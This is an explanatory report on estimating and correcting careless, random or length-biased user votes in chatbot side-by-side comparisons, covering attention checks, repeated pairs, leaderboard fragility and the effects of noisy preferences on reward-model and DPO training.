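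Votes between these two models can't settle which is right, because A's responses are always longer by the same amount. The formula fits the votes equally well with a better A and a small g or with a weaker A and a large g. Votes on other models, or on pairs in which the lengths vary, help to estimate g, but the same problem remains if longer responses tend to contain more useful material.

The padding experiment gives a better estimate because it changes the length without changing the content. Suppose a version with 250 extra tokens of repetition wins 52% of the votes against the original. This corresponds to a g of about 0.32, and adjusting with it would lower A's win rate from 60% to 56.1%. The figure is still approximate, since obvious repetition may annoy readers more than ordinary wordiness does. If so, the experiment underestimates how many votes ordinary wordiness wins, and the wordier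 model's adjusted score is still too high.

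## Measuring how many votes were careless

A company can adjust its scores for position and length without knowing how many of its votes were careless. To estimate that number, it has to study its own users, because no chatbot maker seems to have published a figure for side-by-side prompts. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) had "no way of estimating" the careless share even for Chatbot Arena, because nobody had studied how ordinary visitors to such sites behave.

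The closest thing to an estimate since then comes from the two short public arenas in *RSI Arena*. The organisers counted a vote only if the voter had enough time to read both answers. They also dropped every vote from browsers whose votes mostly failed this check, and filtered out some other votes as noise. Together these rules removed 394 of 1,685 votes (23%) in the first arena and 125 of 1,444 (9%) in the second. The paper doesn't give the minimum time, so nobody else can apply the same rule.

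The organisers also planted comparisons in which one answer was off-topic. Voters chose the on-topic answer in 100 of 102 of these in the first arena and 161 of 167 in the second. Someone picking at random would choose it half the time, so these results imply that only about 4% of votes in the first arena and 7% in the second were random.

The two methods disagree because they flag different people. A careful voter who sees at once that one answer is useless can fail the time check, while a skimmer can pass the other check because an off-topic answer is obvious at a glance. Both figures also come from people who visited a site to compare models. The careless share is probably higher among chatbot users interrupted by a comparison prompt, but these figures don't measure how much higher.

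### What survey researchers use

Many surveys include an instructed-response item, a question that tells people which option to select. Failure rates on such attention checks vary widely. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), 13% of recruits for one study and 9% for another failed checks for attention and bots. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), 50 of 2,171 participants (2%) failed at least one of three checks. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in several countries, about 39% failed the single check, which required people to read the full question to find the instruction.

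Some of this variation comes from the samples and some from the checks. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) re-examines a survey that gave everyone four checks. Pass rates differed between the checks, and passing one was only modestly correlated with passing another, so a single check can't separate attentive people from inattentive ones.

Researchers can also look for careless behaviour in the ordinary answers. Barge and Gehlbach (2012), in *Using the Theory of Satisficing to Evaluate the Quality of Survey Data*, measured four kinds: leaving early, skipping questions, giving the same answer to a whole block of questions, and rushing. Of 20,952 university students in Lithuania, 61% did at least one of these and 13% did at least two. The 61% may overstate carelessness, because it includes the 39% of students who skipped at least one question, and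 they may have chosen not to answer.

Most of these tools need many answers from each person. If a user sees only one side-by-side prompt, their vote can't show repeated identical answers or contradictions between answers. An instructed-response item would work, but it would interrupt the user's task with a question that only tests them. Response time can be measured even for a single vote.

Another method that needs only one answer per person is to randomise the order of the options. Kraemer, Silber and colleagues (2023), in *Satisficing Response Behavior Across Time*, asked people in Germany whether the state or the individual should be responsible for providing adequate housing. When "the state" came first, 78% chose it, compared with 50% when it came last. If the whole gap comes from people who always take the first option, they make up 28% of respondents. On a question about trusting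 other people, the gap was 8 points, which could be chance. The same group answered both questions, so the share depends on the question as well as on the people.

Kraemer and colleagues repeated the questions monthly for six months and found no consistent rise or fall in satisficing. This is mildly reassuring for a company that prompts the same users regularly, but the main analysis covered only people who stayed for all six rounds.

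If a product shows the two responses in random order, counting votes for the first one works the same way, but it misses careless votes cast at random or for the longer response.

### Signs that a product can log

A product can record much more about a vote than a paper questionnaire can, but nearly every sign of carelessness has an innocent explanation:

| Logged sign | What suggests carelessness | What else could produce it |
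|---|---|---|
| Time to vote | Too little time to read even the openings | One response was obviously useless |
| Scrolling | The user never scrolled through a long response | A tall screen, a screen reader, or an opening that settled the matter |
| Visibility | One response never appeared on the screen | A screen reader or a fault in the logging |
| First-position votes | Nearly all of a user's votes go to the first response | Chance, if the user has cast few votes |
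| Next action | The user copies or continues from the rejected response | A misclick, or a use for parts of both |

Visibility is the most useful of these measures. A sighted user can't have compared two responses if one never appeared on the screen. If this happens in 25% of votes on phones, at least roughly a quarter of those votes are careless. The true share may be much higher, because a response can be on the screen without anyone reading it.

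A user's share of first-position votes means little until the user has voted many times. Among 10,000 users who have no preference for either position and cast five votes each, about 310 will choose the first response every time by chance. An even split doesn't prove that a user is careful, since people who click at random or always choose the longer response also split their votes evenly.

The user's next action is informative mainly when it contradicts the vote. If someone votes for one response and then copies code from the other, the vote probably doesn't reflect a preference. Copying from the chosen response is weaker evidence that the vote was careful, because a careless voter also needs an answer and will naturally use the one they clicked.

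### Fast votes on easy pairs

Every product can record how quickly people answer, and a fast answer can be a sign of carelessness, but people also answer quickly when the choice is easy. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

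Judging an angle is much simpler than reading two chatbot responses, so the times themselves don't apply to chatbot votes, but the pattern probably does. Kaufmann and colleagues also report that people often decide faster when their preference is stronger.

Suppose a company collects 1,000 careful votes, 200 on pairs with an obvious winner and 800 on close pairs. It treats any vote cast within ten seconds as careless. If half of the votes on obvious pairs and 5% of those on close pairs are that fast, the rule flags 140 votes, and the company would wrongly conclude that 14% of its votes are careless.

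Xing also calculated that the response time gave 0.035 bits of information per choice about the size of the difference between the bars, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The choice itself gave almost none (0.0001 bits), so the time is worth recording. But 0.035 bits is very little, and a company can learn far more from the average time over many votes than from the time of a single vote.

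A minimum voting time is safest if it is very short, so that it catches only votes cast before the user could have read the opening lines. The company can then check whether speed predicts carelessness among its own users by seeing whether people who usually vote quickly on ordinary pairs also fail more planted tests. Comparing speeds on the planted tests would be misleading if those pairs are unusually easy.

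Slow votes are also ambiguous, because the user may be reading closely, struggling with a hard choice, or away from the screen. Barge and Gehlbach compared each student's pace with the most common pace instead of the average, because some students had left the survey and returned days later. A chatbot can reduce this problem by counting only the time when its page is visible.

### Identical pairs and spoiled responses

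A planted test is a comparison for which the company already knows how a careful user should vote. The simplest is a pair of identical responses. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used such pairs to check raters who were scoring how similar two responses were. The raters gave the identical pairs the highest similarity score in 31 of 32 cases.

In a product, a careful user who sees identical responses should press "tie" or skip. If the prompt offers neither, even careful users have to pick one, and the test shows only which position people favour. Identical pairs don't harm users, because both responses are as good as usual, but users may think the product is broken, as the user who started the *Stupid Feature* thread might have.

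The other option is to deliberately make one response bad. This separates careful votes from random ones even without a tie button, but users who fail the test have just chosen a bad answer and may go on to use it, so a wrong medicine dose or a subtle bug is unacceptable as a test. An off-topic response is much safer because hardly anyone will act on it. After the vote, the product can reveal the test and continue the conversation from the good response.

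The number of spoiled responses can be small. If 20% of votes are random and careful users always pass, about 550 tests are enough to estimate the random share to within 5 percentage points. The operator of a large chatbot could run that many in a day without testing anyone twice, but some users would trust the chatbot less afterwards.

A gentler test uses a response from an older, weaker model that users were happy enough with a year ago, but careful users will sometimes prefer that response. If they choose the newer one 85% of the time, the company needs about 2,150 tests for the same precision, and it first has to measure that rate by paying people to read carefully. The extra votes seem worthwhile because nobody receives a deliberately useless answer. The test also measures attention to ordinary differences in quality, which a test with an off-topic response doesn't.

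### Estimating the random share from repeated pairs

The company can also show someone the same pair twice, some time apart, with the positions swapped. A careful user will usually choose the same response again, whereas someone voting at random will do so half the time. Let c be how often careful users repeat their choice, and o how often all users do. If the careless users all vote at random, their share r is:

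r = (c − o)/(c − 0.5)

If careful users repeat their choice 90% of the time, careless users 50%, and all users together 78%, the share of careless votes is (0.90 − 0.78)/(0.90 − 0.50) = 30%.

This assumes that the same people vote at random both times. People might instead vote at random on a busy day and carefully on a quiet one. The probability that both of a person's votes are careful is then (1 − r)², and otherwise the two votes match half the time. This gives (1 − r)² = (0.78 − 0.50)/(0.90 − 0.50) = 0.70, so only 16% of votes are random. The truth is probably between these two cases.

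Users who always choose the first response change the formula again. Because the positions are swapped, they choose the other response the second time and never repeat their choice. If all careless users are of this kind, their share is (0.90 − 0.78)/0.90 = 13%. The same repeat rate of 78% is therefore consistent with three quite different answers:

| Assumption about careless votes | Careless share |
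|---|---:|
| The same people always vote at random | 30% |
| Anyone may vote at random on any occasion | 16% |
| The same people always choose the first response | 13% |

To separate random voters from always-first voters, the company can leave the order unchanged in half of the repeats. Always-first users then repeat their choice every time instead of never, so the difference between the two repeat rates equals their share, f. With that share known, the formula for the random voters becomes:

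r = (c × (1 − f) − o)/(c − 0.5)

For example, if users repeat their choice 88% of the time in the same order and 78% of the time in the swapped order, f is 10%. The random share is then (0.90 × 0.90 − 0.78)/0.40 = 7.5%, so the total careless share is 17.5%. These estimates hold only if position doesn't influence careful users.

Repeated pairs don't reveal which users always choose the longer response, because these users make the same choice every time in either order and so look even more reliable than careful users. Suppose they make up 20% of users and nobody chooses by position. A repeat rate of 78% then means another 35% vote at random, so the careless share is 55%, not 30%. Repeated pairs therefore need to be combined with a test for length preference, such as the padding experiment.

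The formula's estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that careful users repeat their choice 90% of the time. If the true rate is 80%, the estimated random share falls from 30% to 7%, and if it is 95%, the share rises to 38%.

Real people may be much less consistent than that. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), researchers paid people to compare chatbot responses to their own past queries. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again and preferred the same response in 51 (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called one response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". They could also answer "about the same", which would count as a change, so a prompt with only two buttons might have produced a higher rate. But the researchers had selected pairs whose responses differed substantially, which makes the 68% more surprising.

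If careful users of a product were this inconsistent, an overall rate of 78% would be impossible, so the company has to measure c on its own pairs by paying people to read them carefully both times. It also needs many repeats. Even if the company knows c exactly, the 30% estimate has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points with 1,000 repeats and about 14 with 200.

Repeating a comparison is less practical in ordinary chatbot use than in a paid panel, because a user who has already solved a problem has no reason to compare the same answers again. The user may also remember their earlier choice.

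### Asking other people to judge the same pair

The company can also ask experts to judge the pair, rather than asking the same user twice. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) did this in *Chatbot Arena* for a random sample of votes on the site. The experts were graduate students who spent three to five minutes on each pair and checked facts with a search engine. In comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B, two experts agreed with each other 89.8% of the time and with the original voters 75.3% of the time on average. In comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figures were 79.4% and 78.5%.

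Using agreement between experts as c and their agreement with voters as o gives a random share of about 36% for the Llama comparisons and 3% for the GPT-3.5 ones. The sample was small, so each estimate could easily be off by 20 percentage points. The 36% probably also includes honest mistakes. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference between the two agreement rates to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors, and even an attentive voter might miss an error that takes a search engine to find. These estimates are too rough to fill the gap that Zhao and colleagues pointed out.

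Inside a product, this method also requires permission to show users' conversations to other people. It leaves out preferences that depend on something only the user knows, such as how formal an email to their landlord should be.

### Telling careless votes from close calls

Zhao and colleagues point out that apathetic votes, which are cast at random, look the same in the logs as arbitrary votes, which are cast on close calls. To show how much careful people can disagree, they gave four committed computer science students unlimited time to rate responses to open-ended questions. Agreement ranged from −12 to 27, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A company that removed everyone who disagreed with the majority on such questions would lose many careful voters.

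Even when a vote looks wrong, it is hard to tell whether it was careless. MIT News reported in February 2026 on a study of votes that strongly influenced a model ranking. In some of those votes, users had chosen what appeared to be the clearly worse response. Tamara Broderick, one of the researchers, said those users might have misclicked, not paid attention or not known which response was better.

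More votes on the same pair don't solve the problem. In Xing's model, the odds of a vote depend on the difference in quality multiplied by the voter's attention, plus any default tendency, such as a habit of choosing the left response. With no default tendency, a quality difference of 2 and an attention of 0.5 give the better response 73% of the votes, and so do a difference of 0.5 and an attention of 2. Many votes can therefore give a precise estimate of the product, but not of quality or attention separately.

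A company can tell careful users from random voters when each person votes on many pairs, some of which have a clear winner. Both groups split their votes on close pairs, but careful users mostly agree on the clear ones, while random voters still split. Suppose careful users choose the better response in 90% of clear pairs, and the company counts a user as careful if they choose it in at least eight out of ten. The company would then misclassify about 7% of careful users and 5% of random voters. If it used only three clear pairs and required users to get all three right, it would misclassify 27% of careful users and 12.5% of random voters.

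Few people vote often enough for this. By January 2024, Chatbot Arena had received about 243,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. If a product shows each user one prompt a week and a fifth of the pairs are clear, collecting ten clear pairs per user takes almost a year.

Chiang and colleagues tried a related method that compared each user's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models and flagged users whose votes were very unusual. They tested it on 25 users who had entered repetitive or meaningless messages, such as "hi" a hundred times, and 25 normal users with at least 50 votes. With the stricter of two settings, it flagged 13 of the abnormal users and one normal user. It tended to miss people who behaved abnormally only some of the time, as busy but otherwise careful users do.

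Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing how each user's votes rank the models, because people who disagree about single responses tend to agree more about which models are better overall. This may work for enthusiasts who vote on dozens of models, but it doesn't help if a product compares only two models or if most users vote once or twice.

For most products, estimating the careless share of a group is more realistic than judging individuals. Suppose careful users choose the better response in 90% of clear pairs, while phone users overall do so in 74% and desktop users in 86%. If careless votes are random, they make up 40% of phone votes and 10% of desktop votes. This method works even if each person has voted only once. However, the clear pairs must be equally clear to both groups, so the company should show both the same mix of tasks and response lengths.

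Measuring careless votes depends on what the company stores with each vote. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of disagreement between groups of annotators, could not use two of the four datasets it examined because they no longer recorded who had given each label. The Arena votes analysed in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) don't identify the voter. *SlopBench* (2026) has a public arena with a minimum reading time, but the records of its older votes no longer show exactly which outputs people saw, so nobody can check whether features of those outputs influenced the votes. For each vote, a company should store a pseudonymous user identifier, both responses, their order, the type of device and the time taken.

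## What careless votes do to rankings and trained models

A company can mostly ignore careless votes when it compares only two models and the careless votes are random. Random votes favour neither model, and a popular chatbot can collect enough votes to make up for them.

### Random votes between two models

Let r be the share of votes that are random, and p the chance that a careful user chooses model A. A gets a proportion p of the careful votes and half of the random ones:

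observed win rate = (1 − r)p + r/2

Subtracting one half from both sides shows what happens to A's lead:

observed win rate − 0.5 = (1 − r)(p − 0.5)

On average, random votes shrink a model's lead but don't reverse it. If 60% of careful votes favor model A and 40% of all votes are random, A still wins an average of 56% of the votes.

A smaller lead takes more votes to detect. With n votes, the margin of error of a win rate near 50% is about 0.98/√n, so the margin shrinks in proportion to the lead only if the company collects 1/(1 − r)² times as many votes. With r at 40%, that is about 2.8 times as many. If careful users prefer A 60% of the time, the company needs the following numbers of votes for a margin of error no larger than A's lead:

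| Random share | A's observed win rate | Votes needed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 60% | 96 |
| 20% | 58% | 150 |
| 40% | 56% | 267 |
| 60% | 54% | 600 |
| 80% | 52% | 2,400 |
| 90% | 51% | 9,600 |

A chatbot that asks for millions of comparisons a day can easily collect 9,600 votes. A small product may not, especially if its developer wants a separate result for each language or type of task. Close contests also need more votes, and each extra vote means interrupting a user again. If careful users prefer A only 51% of the time, the company needs 9,600 votes even when none are random and about 27,000 when 40% are, although the choice between two such similar models matters little.

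A company can't measure the true size of A's lead by collecting more votes, because A may win only narrowly overall even when careful users strongly prefer it. The size of the lead matters if A costs more to run and the company wants to know whether the improvement is worth the money.

Random votes can change the winner if they are more common among users who prefer one of the models. Suppose half of the votes comparing models A and B come from phones, where careful users choose A 40% of the time, and half from desktops, where they choose it 56% of the time. If everyone votes carefully, A wins 48% overall. If 60% of the phone votes are random, and so split evenly between the models, A's win rate on phones rises to 46% and its overall win rate to 51%. A gains because the random votes replace careful votes that mostly went to B.

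### Shortcut votes can change the winner

Votes based on a shortcut, such as picking the longer response, don't cancel out if one model's responses have more of the feature that voters look for. Suppose 70% of voters compare the responses carefully and choose model A 45% of the time, so model B is better. The other 30% pick the longer response, which is A's in 80% of pairs. A's win rate is then 55.5% (0.7 × 45% + 0.3 × 80%).

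With 100 votes, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, which is too wide for the company to name a winner. Collecting 10,000 votes narrows the margin to 1 point, but the company will then confidently choose the worse model. In this example, the two models tie when only 14% of votes are shortcuts.

If A's response were longer in half of the pairs, the shortcut votes would act like random ones, and A would win 46.5%. But some models consistently write more than others, and the new model a company is testing may well be wordier than the old one. Showdown's voters strongly favoured longer responses, though they may still have read them.

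Random votes increase the shortcut's effect if they replace careful votes. If 30% of votes are still based on length and another 30% are random, only 40% are careful, and A's win rate rises to 57%.

### Rankings of many models

When more than two models are ranked, random votes can put the wrong model first even if they are spread evenly. This can happen because the Bradley-Terry model combines results against different opponents, and random votes shrink large leads proportionally more than small ones. For example, if 20% of votes are random, no model can win more than 90% of its comparisons on average.

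Random votes can change which model ranks first. Suppose users compare model A only with model D, model B only with model C, and C also with D. Careful users choose A over D 98.2% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 4 points. They choose B over C 81.8% of the time, and C over D equally often, a lead of 1.5 points in each case. B is therefore 3 points ahead of D, and A ranks first. If 20% of the votes are random, A beats D 88.6% of the time, and its lead falls to 2.05 points. The win rates of B over C and C over D fall to 75.4%, or 1.12 points each, so B leads D by 2.24 points and overtakes A.

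Real leaderboards usually give each model a mix of opponents, which reduces this effect. The effect is still a reason to compare the leading models directly with each other, instead of relying on the margin by which each beats an old one.

Zhao and colleagues simulated random votes on a real leaderboard. They took about 55,000 published votes from Chatbot Arena, treated the resulting ranking of 64 models as correct, and replaced some of the votes with random ones. They then tracked three arbitrarily chosen models:

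| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

With 10% random votes, two of the three models moved by five places. These movements look more like luck than a steady effect of noise. Llama-2-13b-chat fell two places with 5% random votes but ended up five places higher with 10%. Mistral moved away from the middle of the table, although random votes should on average pull a model towards it.

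Chance affects a model's win rate more when the model has few votes. An average model in this dataset took part in about 1,800 comparisons. Replacing a tenth of them with random votes typically shifts its win rate by about 0.5 percentage points through chance alone. For a model with 180 comparisons, the typical shift is about 1.7 points. If many models have similar scores, a shift of that size can move one of them past several others in the ranking.

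Zhao and colleagues note that the three models together appeared in less than 10% of the votes. Any three of the 64 models would appear in about that share, since each comparison involves two models, so many other ranks on that leaderboard were probably just as easy to move. But a model with 1,800 comparisons already has a typical sampling error of 1.2 points, more than twice the shift from the random votes. The original ranks were therefore uncertain too, and the simulation overstates the damage by treating them as correct.

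Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found a stronger effect in the same dataset. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, they changed the top model by removing 2 of 57,477 votes, or 0.003%. Their algorithm estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models' scores, removes the most influential votes, and fits the scores again to check that the order changes. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the top model.

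In both of the removed votes, one of the two leading models had lost to a much weaker one, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such upsets have a large effect on the scores because they are so unlikely under the Bradley-Terry model. Random votes produce upsets like these. If 10% of votes are random, a model that should always beat a weak opponent loses about 5% of the time, and which of two leading models has more of these losses is partly luck.

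The finding doesn't prove that the two votes were careless, or that the leaderboard was badly wrong. The models that swapped places were two versions of GPT-4 with nearly equal scores, and any ranking is fragile when the leaders are that close. Huang and colleagues also changed the top team in a basketball ranking, which was based on game results rather than votes, by removing 17 of 109,892 games.

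The most robust ranking of chatbots came from MT-bench, for which experts judged answers to 80 purpose-written questions. Changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 human votes (2.7%). Careful judges may partly explain this, but MT-bench also compared only six models and used questions designed to tell them apart. A company that publishes or acts on a ranking can run the same check on its own votes. If removing a few votes changes the winner, the company should treat the leading models as tied.

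### When some comparisons get less attention

Xing shows that a ranking can come out wrong even if nobody votes by position or length and users prefer the better model in every pair. The theory concerns log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. In the Bradley-Terry model, this is simply the difference between two scores. Xing assumes that for each pair:

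log-odds = default + attentiveness × true difference in quality

If there is no default (a tendency unrelated to quality) and attentiveness is the same for every pair, inattention does little harm. Suppose A is 1 point better than B, and B is 1 point better than C. With an attentiveness of 0.5, the log-odds are 0.5 for A over B, 0.5 for B over C and 1 for A over C. Scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 reproduce all three. The gaps are half as large as they should be, but the order is right. The company needs more votes, though, because the number required grows with the inverse square of attentiveness, so halving attentiveness quadruples it.

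Votes cast by default can be easy to fit with scores and still rank models in the wrong order. If users tend to vote for a familiar format and one model always uses it, that model's score rises by a fixed amount. The scores then fit the votes perfectly, so a good fit isn't evidence that the scores measure quality.

The trouble with uneven attentiveness is that the results of different pairs no longer agree with each other. For any set of scores, A's lead over C must equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. If users pay much more attention to one of the pairs, the votes break this rule, and the fitted scores have to compromise. Xing gives an example in which A, B and C have true qualities of 2, 1 and 0. With one choice of attentiveness, the numbers are:

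| Pair | True difference | Attentiveness | Log-odds | Better model's win rate | Win rate implied by the fitted scores |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A and B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 48.3% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 56.6% |
| B and C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62.2% | 58.3% |

The better model wins every pair. But if each pair gets the same number of votes, the fitted scores are about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C, which puts B first.

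The mistake comes from the comparisons with C. In those, A leads C by 0.1 and B leads C by 0.5, so B should lead A by 0.4. In the direct comparison, A leads B by 0.1. The fit gives the direct comparison two-thirds of the weight, because the indirect estimate combines the errors of two comparisons. B still comes out ahead by about 0.07 (0.4 × 1/3 − 0.1 × 2/3). Collecting more votes in the same proportions makes the company more confident that B is best without correcting the mistake.

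Something similar could happen if a company compares B with C on desktops but tests A mainly on phones, where users read less. The simplest remedy is to collect more direct votes between the leading models. In this example, A comes first once the pair of A and B has more than about twice as many votes as each of the other pairs.

Xing also tested whether real votes break the rule, using Chatbot Arena data. After removing ties and pairs with fewer than 100 remaining votes, 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models were left. Even the best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds unexplained. A limited number of votes always produces some mismatch, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes that followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Their mismatch averaged 2.5%, and it reached 4.2% in only 0.8% of the sets.

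The Bradley-Terry model therefore doesn't describe these votes perfectly, but uneven attention is only one possible reason. As Xing points out, the data combine many voters and many kinds of question. If model A is best at code and model B at poetry, and users ask different things when different models are paired, the results can conflict even if everyone reads carefully. Random votes could also contribute, since they shrink large leads more than small ones. The evidence of a misfit was weaker when Xing counted ties as half-wins (p = 0.06). The misfit was also small, so it doesn't show that the ranking on Chatbot Arena was wrong.

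### Training on votes with random errors

Researchers study how careless votes affect training by reversing some of the votes in a set of human preferences. A reversed vote, or flip, does more damage than a random one, because a random vote agrees with the careful choice half the time. Flipping 20% of the votes therefore does the same damage as making 40% of them random.

In an early experiment, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained a small language model with 770 million parameters using direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the chatbot from the preferences without a separate reward model. Their paper, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, reports that below 30% wrong preferences, each additional 10 percentage points of errors lowered the win rate against the untrained model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase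 lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the preferences were wrong.

Newer experiments also find that moderate noise does limited damage. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, flipped 20% or 40% of the preferences in two datasets, one of dialogues and one of summaries. For DPO, they compared the trained chatbot's responses with those of the model they had started from. To test a reward model, they had it pick the best of 20 responses from the starting model and compared that with the starting model's usual response. GPT-5 judged the comparisons, and the figures are win rates against the starting model in percent:

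| Starting model and data | Reward model, no flips | 20% flips | 40% flips | DPO, no flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-3B, dialogues | 80.0 | 78.3 | 69.7 | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 79.4 | 76.4 | 69.1 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogues | 63.4 | 55.5 | 43.9 | 75.4 | 68.2 | 58.2 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | 81.3 | 76.2 | 63.3 | 73.9 | 65.4 | 54.5 |

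On average, flipping 20% of the labels lowered scores by 4 points with a reward model and 7 with DPO, while flipping 40% lowered them by 15 and 17. In one case, choosing with the reward model was worse than not choosing (43.9%). These results are for standard training. Wang and colleagues also propose training methods that correct for noise.

The amount of data stayed the same in these tests, which makes random votes look more harmful than they would be for a company that can collect more data. By the formula for random votes, a dataset with 20% flips is as useful as a set of careful votes 36% its size, and one with 40% flips is as useful as a set 4% its size. A larger dataset would presumably undo some of the damage. The original preferences also contained errors, so the column without flips doesn't show what perfectly careful votes would achieve.

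Random labels had a similar effect in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a paper on training reward models with graded preferences. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell from 84.3% to 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were random. It fell to 53.2%, little better than guessing, when all of them were. Scores on reasoning and difficult chat questions fell more than scores on safety. Interrupted users are probably also most likely to vote carelessly on reasoning and difficult chat questions, because these take the most effort to judge.

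Some of the damage may not show up in a reward model's accuracy. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on about 160,000 preferences and found that flipping 10% of them lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But that model ranked a different response higher in 11% of test pairs than one trained on the original preferences did. Part of that difference may be ordinary variation between training runs. With 30% of the preferences flipped, the two models disagreed on 20% of pairs.

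Wu also measured the gap between the reward models' scores for the chosen and the rejected response. For the smaller model, the average gap halved when 16% of preferences were flipped, and for the larger one, at 33%. If all the gaps halve, the same response still scores highest, just as uniform inattention leaves a ranking in the right order. Smaller gaps can matter in later training, where developers usually penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its starting point. The same penalty then keeps the chatbot closer to that point, but the company can reduce the penalty.

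A reward model's own scores don't show whether it learned from good votes. Wu had each reward model choose the best of up to 64 responses. The scores of the chosen responses rose with the number of candidates, even when the model had learned from completely random votes, because the highest of 64 scores tends to be higher than the highest of two. A reward model trained on the original preferences scored the responses chosen by the model trained on random votes no higher than responses picked blindly.

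### Training on shortcut votes

A reward model can't predict random voting errors from the two responses, so with enough data the errors tend to average out. But if users often take a shortcut, such as choosing the longer response, length helps to predict their votes, and the model learns to reward length in the same way as it learns to reward correct answers.

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares the two kinds of error directly. The researchers trained a model with DPO on human preferences about dialogues. They flipped some of the preferences at random, or flipped pairs selected by length so that shorter responses won more often. They then measured how often the trained model favoured the response that people had chosen in test pairs:

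| Preferences flipped | Random flips | Flips that favour shorter responses |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

Flipping 10% of the preferences at random lowered the model's score by 1 percentage point, while flipping 10% according to length lowered it by almost 12, leaving the model barely better than chance. A training method designed for noisy preferences held up when 10% were flipped according to length, but did worse than chance at 20%.

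The exact figures may be unreliable, because accuracy was lower with 10% length-based flips than with 20%, which suggests that it varied between training runs. The damage was also easy to see because the artificial shortcut taught the model to favour short responses, while people tend to favour long ones, so the model conflicted with the test preferences. A shortcut towards longer responses would be harder to detect, because the test preferences would probably favour them too.

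Errors also do more harm when they cluster on certain pairs than when they are spread evenly. When Wu reversed the 30% of preferences on which the two responses had the closest scores, the reward model learned almost nothing useful. Reversing the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. Gao and colleagues had found no significant difference between evenly spread errors and errors concentrated on close pairs, but their labels for close pairs were at worst random, whereas Wu reversed every one. Careless users are more likely to produce random labels than reversed ones. Still, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts, so real errors are unlikely to be spread evenly.

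Random errors may also lead a reward model to rely on a shortcut such as length. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original preferences to 0.29 with 30% random flips. Perhaps noise hides subtle signs of a good response sooner than it hides something as simple as length. With 50% flips, the preferences contained no information, but the reward model still tended to rank longer responses higher (a rank correlation of 0.39). That tendency must therefore have come from the network or the way Wu trained it.

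Further training can turn a slight preference into a strict rule. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a study of how raters' condition affects their choices, gives the example of a bias that raises the chance of a response being chosen from 50% to 53%. In the Bradley-Terry model, that is a difference in score of only 0.12 points. But if the bias favours length, a system that always picks the higher score will choose the longer of two otherwise equal responses every time. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier research in which training with a reward model greatly amplified a slight preference for length in the data.

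Trained models seem to exaggerate such preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and AI judges on pairs of responses that differed in a single feature. The models rated the more structured version higher 89.5% of the time and the wordier version higher 60.1% of the time. Across all the features tested, their choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. The study doesn't show how much of this came from careless votes.

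A company can easily miss a learned shortcut if it tests its reward model on votes from the same users. In the earlier example, careful users choose A 45% of the time, and the other 30% of voters choose the longer response. If careful users' preference doesn't depend on length, A wins 61.5% of the votes on pairs where its response is longer (0.7 × 45% + 0.3 × 100%). On these pairs, a reward model that always favours A will agree with 61.5% of the votes, while one that always favours B, as most careful users do, will agree with only 38.5%. The company would keep the worse reward model unless it also tested both on pairs judged by people who had read the two responses.

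## Filtering and weighting the votes

A company with careless votes in its data can drop the suspicious votes, drop the users who cast them, or give some users' votes less weight. It can also keep every vote and allow for errors when it fits the scores or trains the chatbot. Some votes are easy to rule out, such as those cast when one response had failed to load. Others only look suspicious, and any rule that removes them will remove some careful votes too.

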